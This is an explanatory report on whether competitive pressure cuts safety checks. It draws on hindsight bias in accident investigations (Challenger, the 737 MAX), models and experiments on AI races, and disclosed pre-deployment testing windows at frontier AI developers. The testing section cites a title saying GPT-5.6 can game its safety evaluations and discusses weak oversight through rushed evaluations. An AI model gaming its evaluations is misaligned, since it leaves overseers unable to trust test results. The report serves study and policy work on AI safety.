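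Witnesses can also misremember their own views, so an engineer who testifies that he saw an accident coming may have been less sure at the time than he remembers. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Weeks or months later, when people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. The bias doesn't affect every kind of judgement equally. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, but their memories of what they had expected still shifted towards what happened.

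### The projects that did not fail

The night before *Challenger*'s launch, managers compared temperatures only for the flights on which O-rings had shown heat damage or leaks. Those flights had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F (12°C to 24°C), with no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without problems. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring trouble, but only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with trouble was about 1 in 300.

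Studying only accidents can mislead investigators about schedule pressure. Suppose that 10 out of 100 large engineering programmes had an accident, and investigators found schedule pressure in nine of those ten. How strongly this suggests that pressure is dangerous depends on how many of the other 90 programmes were also under pressure.

| Accident-free programmes under pressure | Accidents with pressure | Accidents without pressure | Risk ratio |
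|---|---|---|---|
| 81 of 90 | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 |
| 72 of 90 | 9 of 81 (11%) | 1 of 19 (5%) | 2.1 |
| 45 of 90 | 9 of 54 (17%) | 1 of 46 (2%) | 7.7 |

The risk ratio is the accident rate with pressure divided by the rate without it. Pressure makes no difference in the top row and a very large difference in the bottom row, but the ten accident files are identical in all three rows, so investigators could not learn from them which row is true. If 85 of the 90 accident-free programmes had been under pressure, programmes under pressure would have had a lower accident rate (9 of 94) than those without it (1 of 6).

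Investigators could calculate the ratio from records of all 100 programmes, but accidents are so rare that a single one could change it substantially. In the bottom row, the ratio would fall from 7.7 to about 3.5 if one of the nine accidents had happened in a programme without pressure instead. Programmes under pressure might also be more complex, and more dangerous for that reason.

The nine-in-ten figure may be too high, because investigators search a failed programme for signs of pressure far more thoroughly than anyone searches a successful one. Denrell, who studies how organisations learn from one another, told Stanford GSB (2004) that people tend to call a decision visionary or reckless depending on how it turns out. Similarly, people could call an ambitious launch date undue pressure only if the programme had an accident.

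### How methods shape the causes that investigators find

The causes in an accident report also depend on what the investigators look for. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight investigation manuals and found that the causes an investigation identifies reflect its manual's assumptions about how accidents happen. They also found that these causes typically become the problems to fix. Investigators whose manual focuses on equipment and operators, for example, may never ask about delivery dates.

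This study examined manuals, so it can't show how much the choice of manual matters in practice. A better test would give the same accident to several teams with different manuals. The 737 MAX crashes offer a rough comparison. The House committee's staff made production pressure a main theme, while Indonesia's accident investigators left it off their list of contributing factors. But the two groups had different jobs and different evidence. A count of accident reports that mention schedule pressure would partly measure how often investigators look for it.

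Hurry is also an easy cause to find, because most work involves some compromise between speed and care. The Chemical Engineer's *The Imperfections of Accident Analysis* describes how people demand thoroughness once hindsight shows that efficiency was the wrong choice. Investigators face such compromises too, and *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) notes that everyday work pressures affect how people apply even advanced investigation methods.

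Explanations can carry over from one accident to the next. After the loss of *Columbia*, the investigation board invited Vaughan to join its staff, and she wrote a chapter of its report. Her research on *Challenger* was a good reason to ask her, but her involvement means the board's comparison between *Columbia*'s foam and *Challenger*'s O-rings doesn't independently confirm her theory. Reiman and Rollenhagen argue that major accidents don't always disprove theories of safety, because people can explain an accident afterwards in a way that fits what they already believed.

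### Tracing a decision through documents

Investigators can answer some of these objections by relying on documents written before the accident, by people who didn't know how events would end. Vaughan's *Theorizing disaster* describes using this method to reconstruct NASA's decisions about the O-rings. Her view that NASA's staff had mostly followed the rules came partly from an in-depth study of the three most controversial apparent violations, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She also said in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that the Commission's hearings had under-represented working engineers. The hearings could therefore give an investigator a different picture from the documents.

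Trying to see events as people saw them at the time may reduce hindsight bias, but the evidence is mixed. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but suggests that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might work. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome rated its probability at 59% on average, then at 49% when asked to judge it from an earlier viewpoint, a drop about as large as the usual bias. However, Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore what they knew, and Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it.

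Thiokol's files contain some direct evidence that other work delayed the O-ring repairs. Ebeling wrote in October 1985 that manufacturing and quality staff wanted to help but had other significant work to do. He also complained of paperwork and resistance from other departments, so more time might have solved only part of the problem. Competition gave Thiokol a reason to act faster on safety. Boisjoly warned in a memo on 22 July 1985 that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if Thiokol didn't solve the O-ring problem in time.

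The documents are less helpful in explaining why Thiokol's managers approved the launch. The Rogers Commission had the charts that Thiokol's engineers sent to NASA that evening, which record their technical concerns, but the evidence about the managers' motives comes mostly from testimony after the accident. Boeing's records are stronger evidence of motive. The minutes from 2013 and the chief technical pilot's message from 2017, both written before the first crash, connect Boeing's wish to avoid extra pilot training with how it presented the MCAS software.

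### Comparing decisions and near misses

Comparing decisions within one programme can show whether people behaved differently when the pressure changed. NASA postponed *Challenger*'s launch because of crosswinds on 27 January, the day before the accident, so the schedule didn't prevent every delay. In 1985 it had also cancelled a mission days before launch because of a satellite fault, and the cancellation disrupted several later flights. Pressure may have mattered most when the evidence of danger was disputed, as it was for the effect of cold on the O-rings, but two cases aren't enough to establish that.

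An earlier oversight suggests that schedule pressure wasn't the whole explanation. The second shuttle flight produced the deepest O-ring erosion that engineers saw on this type of joint before the *Challenger* accident, but the Rogers Commission found that none of the reviews before the third flight considered it. Both flights took place before NASA began to accelerate its launch schedule in 1982, so the faster schedule can't explain why the reviews first overlooked the problem, though it could have made the problem harder to fix later.

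The Commission also had records of how long crews trained for many flights, including successful ones, so this evidence doesn't come only from failures. Training time was shrinking as the flight rate rose. By January 1986, crews due to fly after *Challenger* were forecast to have significantly less time to train than they wanted. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the Commission that, for the first time, somebody was going to have to delay a launch because its crew wasn't ready. This is good evidence that a crowded schedule can leave less time for safety preparation, though a lack of crew training didn't cause the accident.

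Near misses are more common than disasters, so they allow more comparisons. O-ring trouble on seven flights made it possible to detect the effect of temperature. An investigator could study schedule pressure similarly, by measuring the spare time before each launch and checking whether reviewers accepted more unresolved problems when there was less. The fatigue-related incident of 6 January 1986 is less useful, because one near miss can't show how often tired crews worked without incident.

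The published evidence on the 737 MAX isn't enough for a similar comparison. The pilots on the flight before the Lion Air crash recovered control, but that isn't evidence about Boeing's schedule. For a useful comparison, researchers would need internal records from other new aircraft, including some that were developed under commercial pressure and flew safely. Airbus's A320neo would be an obvious candidate because it competed for the same customers.

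### From one case to a general risk

The evidence from Boeing supports the claim that a commercial goal influenced what the company told pilots and how it wanted them trained. One well-documented case is enough to show that an experienced engineering company can weaken a safety step for commercial reasons. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the *Challenger* accident, also found commercial pressure. It concluded that Thiokol had reversed its recommendation to satisfy its customer, NASA. But the commission was more cautious about the flight schedule, writing that the need to launch a certain number of flights on time "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns".

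Proof that schedule pressure weakened a safety step wouldn't prove that the pressure caused the accident, because the accident might have happened anyway. An investigator would also need evidence that the step would have revealed the danger and that managers would have acted on it. For example, if a missing test had a 60% chance of revealing the fault, and managers had a 50% chance of delaying the launch after seeing that result, running the test would have had only a 30% chance of delaying the launch.

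Accident reports alone can't show how often schedule pressure leads to accidents, because they leave out comparable projects that went well. The research on drug approvals includes both drugs that caused known safety problems and drugs that didn't. It has less detail than accident reports about what people were thinking, but it can estimate how much more often problems follow decisions made close to a deadline.

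## What do race models and race experiments show?

Accident investigations provide little evidence on whether rivalry shortens schedules (the first link). Economists and AI researchers have studied this question with mathematical models, in which rivals can have good reason to give up safety for speed even though a disaster would hurt them too. Whether they do depends on assumptions about the prize, the rivals' hostility and the cost of being safe. In experiments, people behave slightly worse on average when there is more competition, but the results differ a lot between experiments.

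### A race with one winner

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model describes them with five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than corner-cutting.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
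- *c* − *s* is the team's score. The team with the highest score wins.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

Only the winner's safety matters. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. We can find the safety level they settle on as follows:

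1. If both choose the same *s*, each has a 50% chance of winning.
2. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*.
3. Winning instead of the rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*.
4. In the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/2.
5. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), so neither team wants to change. If this comes to more than 1, both choose complete safety.

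When *µ* and enmity (*e*) are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | *µ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
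| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. When nobody knows any capability, a team with four rivals wins only a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness rarely harms it, but cutting safety still improves its chances of winning. There are exceptions, however. For example, if each team knows only its own capability, *µ* is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

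The race can also become more dangerous when two teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader can then choose a high level of safety without being overtaken only if it is well ahead. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety level above 0.3, its rival would benefit from cutting safety far enough to overtake it. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.9, the chance would be 10%.

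### When the leader can lose

In that model the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a version with two states. The chance of winning depends on the lead in score and on how *decisive* the race is, written *m*:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

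With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. More decisive races (those with a higher *m*) are usually more dangerous, because a small safety shortcut then greatly improves a state's chance of winning. When the outcome depends almost entirely on luck, both states choose complete safety.

Luck also changes how information affects safety. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (*m*) exceeds about 6, and more dangerous above that. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a new field and high when a technology is an improved version of an existing one. If so, publishing capabilities could improve safety at first and reduce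 it later.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. In the late 1950s, for example, the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force and hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. This case shows a state speeding up because it wrongly believed it was behind, but it doesn't show that the state weakened safety checks. The cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, which is much weaker evidence than testing it on every race of a certain kind.

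### When regulating a race helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Developers earn money from products in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Developers who skip precautions save money and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than product sales. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If both developers are unsafe, they finish sooner, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round as two safe developers would, unless a setback ruins them. Both would do better being safe if the chance of a setback is above 33%, because 1.5 × 0.67 is about 1. But an unsafe developer beats a safe one, so when developers copy each other, the group moves to safety only if the chance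 is above 78%.

Regulation therefore helps when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Above that range developers choose safety anyway, and below it a safety rule lowers their average earnings. With more than two developers, the range where regulation helps gets wider, and developers no longer reliably choose safety by themselves at any level of risk.

These thresholds leave out harm to the public because Han and colleagues measured welfare by the earnings of those in the race. Their results were similar when they tested setbacks that hit rivals. If an AI failure mainly hurt people outside the race, a safety rule could be worthwhile at a much lower level of risk.

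In a long race, product sales matter more than the prize. In the model, customers may find out that a product is unsafe and refuse to use it. The table shows what a developer earns per round with the model's standard values, excluding setbacks.

| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Unsafe products never found out | Found out 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.96 |
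| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.04 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 1.28 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer gains more by being unsafe if nobody finds out, but more by being safe if the chance of discovery is 60%. Being safe is better at 60% partly because a safe developer takes over the market when customers reject its rival's product.

Being caught cutting corners on safety has little effect in a short race, because the developer loses that round's sales but keeps its progress towards the prize. Safety that helps a product sell can therefore remove the incentive to cut corners only if developers care enough about sales compared with finishing first.

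### Assumptions that create or remove the race

All three models assume that a developer gains speed by giving up safety. This assumption is close to the second link, that short schedules reduce safety testing, so the models can't be evidence for that link. They show what rivals would do if the assumption were true.

The danger from the race can disappear even if teams recover only part of the score they lose to safety. Suppose that in the two-team model each unit of safety still lowers a team's score by 1 point, but the team regains half a point because customers prefer a reliable product. Cutting safety then gains a team half as much as before. With *µ* and *e* at 1, the teams choose a safety level of 1 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero. If teams regained only a quarter of a point, the chance would be 33%. The effect applies only to precautions that customers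 notice.

The models also assume that staying out of the race offers little protection. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental tasks. When there are more firms, each spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a certain point, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As UChicago Harris (2026) explains, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

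In the same model, if one firm can convince its rivals that it will go slowly, they should slow down too. Giving firms more resources can also make AGI safer if there are few firms, because they can then pursue both speed and safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous if there are many.

A developer can have reasons to hurry or wait that don't depend on being first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a single AI developer, which loses something by delaying even without rivals. In this model, the developer does best by giving its new AI system to cyber defenders before releasing it to everyone.

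### An experiment with Safe and Unsafe choices

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a game based on Han and colleagues' model. Each participant represented a company and raced against one other person. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main regressions cover 338.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Unsafe moved a player forward by 1.5 steps, compared with 1 for Safe, and earned more money in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

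A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum. The table shows expected earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round.

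| Maximum risk | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At 10%, a player does better with Unsafe whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player choosing between these two strategies does best by picking the same one as the rival.

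Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble didn't predict their choices in the race.

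The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But the researchers added and ran this group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other differences, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

### What went with Unsafe choices

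The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The estimated strength of this pattern depends on the statistical model. In one of the main models, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had chosen Unsafe. The researchers had preregistered a type of model that allows for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe throughout. With that type, the odds ratio was 1.3, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). It may understate the effect, though, because copying would itself make some pairs choose Unsafe more often than others.

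The evidence that falling behind led people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was only just significant (*p* = 0.048). It wasn't significant in a model that left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Choosing Unsafe also moves a player ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from a player's habit of choosing Unsafe.

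Race models disagree about what a player who is behind should do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, weaker teams take more risks when each team knows only its own capability. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a laggard that isn't very capable avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The experiment is a poor guide to AI developers because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, whereas an AI developer that comes second can still have an accident with its own model. Under the experiment's rule, with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chose Safe once and then copied a rival who always chose Unsafe would finish half a step behind but expect to earn more than the winner (16.6 points compared with 11.8).

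The more basic problem is that the experiment can't show that competition increased unsafe choices, because every participant had one rival and the same prize. Only the maximum risk changed between groups. People chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, but they might have done so without a rival, since Unsafe also paid more in each round. At most, the experiment suggests that people already in a race respond to how their rival behaves.

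### Experiments that vary competition

Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, varied the number of players (two or eight) and how the prize was awarded. The prize either went to the best performer or was drawn by a lottery in which better performance improved a player's chances. People were especially prone to take more risks when there were eight players and the best performer was sure to win. This fits the theory that races are most dangerous when there are many competitors and the top performer is certain to win, although players in this contest risked only their own results.

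Having a competitor doesn't always make people take more risks. Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson, in *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, randomly assigned 115 people to play a card game with or without competition. Competition raised physiological arousal but had no overall effect on how much risk people took. A study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

The largest test, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), measured moral behaviour instead of risk. Its organisers asked 45 research teams to each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments. About half the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured donations or generosity. The organisers ran all 45 experiments and reported every result, so journals' preference for striking findings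 couldn't distort the average.

Competition made moral behaviour worse by 0.09 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person who competed behaved less morally than about 53% of those who didn't. The true effect varied widely between experimental designs, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these effects also follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of such experiments. A single experiment on competition, including one that imitates an AI race, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

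None of these three studies measured safety checks. In Hill and Stein's survey experiment, which comes closer to AI testing, researchers who expected strong competition did fewer quality checks. A more direct experiment would give teams the same product to test, randomly assign them no rival, a distant rival or a close one, and let them decide when to release it. The experimenters could plant hazards in the product and count how many each team missed.

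## Has safety testing time at frontier AI developers shrunk?

Outside testers reportedly had about six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Since September 2024, most of the testing windows that companies and evaluators have disclosed have lasted between three working days and three weeks. That is a large drop, but GPT-4 is the only model with a window that long, and windows since then have lengthened as well as shortened. Developers publish much less about how long their own staff spend testing, though insiders have described rushed tests at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025.

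### The record of testing windows

Most of the table comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen's list of testing periods that developers and evaluators have stated publicly. An AI model did the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. In the table, "company document" usually means a system card, the report on abilities and safety that a developer publishes with a new model.

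| Model and release date | Who tested it | Time before release | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers who spoke to the Financial Times | About six months | Anonymous testimony |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Company document |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About ten weeks | Inferred from company document |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Anonymous testimony |
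| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Evaluator report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Company document |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Evaluator report |
| o3, April 2025 | Testers who spoke to the Financial Times | Under a week | Anonymous testimony |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or "three weeks" | Company document; evaluator report |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | Company document |
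| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Evaluator report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Under a week | Company document |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Evaluator report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Company document |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Company document |
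| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Company document |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Evaluator report |

The claim that testing fell from months to days depends on using GPT-4 as the starting point. OpenAI says it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before GPT-4's release, which is consistent with a long period of testing. But it didn't state how long each expert had access.

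Following one evaluator's work with one developer is more informative. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK AI Security Institute's time with Anthropic's models rose from under a week to 8 days, then fell to 3 working days. In July 2026, some testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. This suggests that testing time fell again in 2026, but the testers didn't say which models they meant.

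The list leaves out every model for which nobody disclosed how long testers had access. It has no window for any Google model after Gemini 1.5 Pro, or for any Meta or xAI model. The missing windows could be longer or shorter than the disclosed ones. A developer has little reason to advertise a short window, but an evaluator may mention one to warn readers about weak results.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task). METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so the test probably understated what o3 could do.

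A shortage of time seems to have prevented Apollo Research from formally assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. This is unusually direct evidence that short schedules reduce safety testing (the second link), though it covers only one evaluator's part of the testing.

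### What insiders said about GPT-4o and o3

In a July 2024 Washington Post article, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o said that some safety staff had felt pressure to speed through a new set of tests to meet a May launch date chosen by the company's leaders. The tests were meant to detect catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and the team compressed them into a single week despite complaints from employees. One of the three said that OpenAI had planned its launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

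A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that they had taken one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team didn't want to repeat the experience. The team had prepared by doing dry runs and scheduling human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that they would launch an earlier version, which had already been tested, if the results were alarming. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

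The one-week figure is fairly secure because OpenAI's representative agreed about the length of the tests. The article is weaker evidence that OpenAI missed anything, because nobody in it named a planned test the team had dropped. But the rush did affect the people who had to interpret the results. The team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders on risks, that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

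The Financial Times made a broader claim in April 2025, based on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). These people, who were OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months (*OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025, Jikguard's copy of a ZDNet article). One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the tests (Windows Central, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*).

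The sources also criticised which models OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to see whether extra training would bring out dangerous abilities. A former technical employee objected that the company tested checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development, instead of the version it released.

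OpenAI replied that automating some tests had made its process more efficient and let it reduce the time. It said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said that there was no agreed requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story a week later, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

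OpenAI therefore disputed that testing had become worse, but not that it had become shorter. Many outlets repeated the story, but their articles all depend on the same eight people, so they aren't separate confirmation. Insiders may also see only part of the testing. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that the employee could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it.

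The claim that testers had less than a week with o3 seems to conflict with METR's account. METR said its work took three weeks, while OpenAI reported 15 days in its system card for o3 and a smaller model. These could be the same period, since three working weeks are 15 working days. The claim of less than a week could also be true if it refers to a different version of o3. METR tested earlier checkpoints, but OpenAI also gave outside assessors the final launch candidates, and some assessors may have had those for only a few days.

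### Why days are hard to compare

Internal and outside testers can have very different amounts of time with the same model, so a reported testing time depends on which group it covers. Outside red teamers started work on versions of GPT-4o in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch, but OpenAI's preparedness team had one week for its evaluations.

Starting early gives testers more days, but Charnock and colleagues warn that over a window of 20 business days, the version evaluators receive may become too different from the one the company deploys. Safeguards can also change late. Before the release of GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test whether the final safeguard configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside red teamers had confirmed that this configuration blocked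 all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified.

The end of a testing window can also be unclear. The US government cleared GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and the model went live on 9 July, according to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*. A passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6* shows that OpenAI was still testing its safeguards during a preview period. Ending the window at the release instead of the clearance adds 13 days.

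The amount of work done in a day of testing also varies. Automation can increase it, while usage caps reduce it. Staff hours would measure effort better, but developers rarely disclose them. GPT-5's system card reports that more than 70 experts from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, took part in several weeks of red teaming. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the commentary site Mindscale reports more than 1,000 hours of testing under an outside bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws. At 40 hours a week, that would take one person about six months or 25 people one week. The same article describes the UK AI Security Institute's testing time for that model only as "brief".

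Longer system cards suggest that developers now report more kinds of testing. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 had 6 pages of assessment, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). Anthropic may have improved its testing, or it may have started publishing results it used to keep private.

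### Smaller and more frequent releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, counts 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, an average of about one a month for each company. Many releases are small. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to improve its tone and use fewer teasing phrases, such as "You'll never believe". Testing such an update for six months would make little sense.

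New models also vary in how much they improve on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 that is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. A short test may be enough to confirm that such a model is no more dangerous than one already in use.

Frequent releases also limit how long each testing window can be. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. A window of 20 business days, or four weeks, would take up 38% of that gap. A six-month window would be possible only if testing of several models overlapped. A developer could still do more outside testing per year than before, even if it did less for each model.

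### Late and missing safety reports

Sometimes the public can't tell how long a developer tested a model because the developer releases it without a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document similar to a system card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April 2025 that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was coming, but Google hadn't published one a week later. Fortune also reported that OpenAI released the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after the product.

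OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, according to CyberScoop. The security company SplxAI then tested the model and found it three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in finding problems. But nobody could compare its result with OpenAI's own, because OpenAI had not published a report.

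Some assessments come out after a model's release even when its system card is out by then. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk, and published its review on 12 March. An outside review at that stage can still lead a company to add safeguards or withdraw a model, but it can't inform the decision to release it.

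A company that hasn't published a test report may still have finished its tests, because writing up results takes time and a hurried company could put that off. But until the report is published, outsiders can't check whether the tests were finished.

### How much time do the standards call for?

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, says that giving evaluators at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret this as requiring signatories to give evaluators that much time for most evaluations. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

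Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. This is a judgement about how evaluations work, not a measurement of what evaluators found when given different amounts of time.

Another standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), draws on consultation with 23 experts to set out what developers should report about tests of chemical and biological dangers. One criterion is that a report should state how long people had to interpret the results before deployment. The criterion sets no minimum, so a developer could meet it by reporting that it allowed one day.

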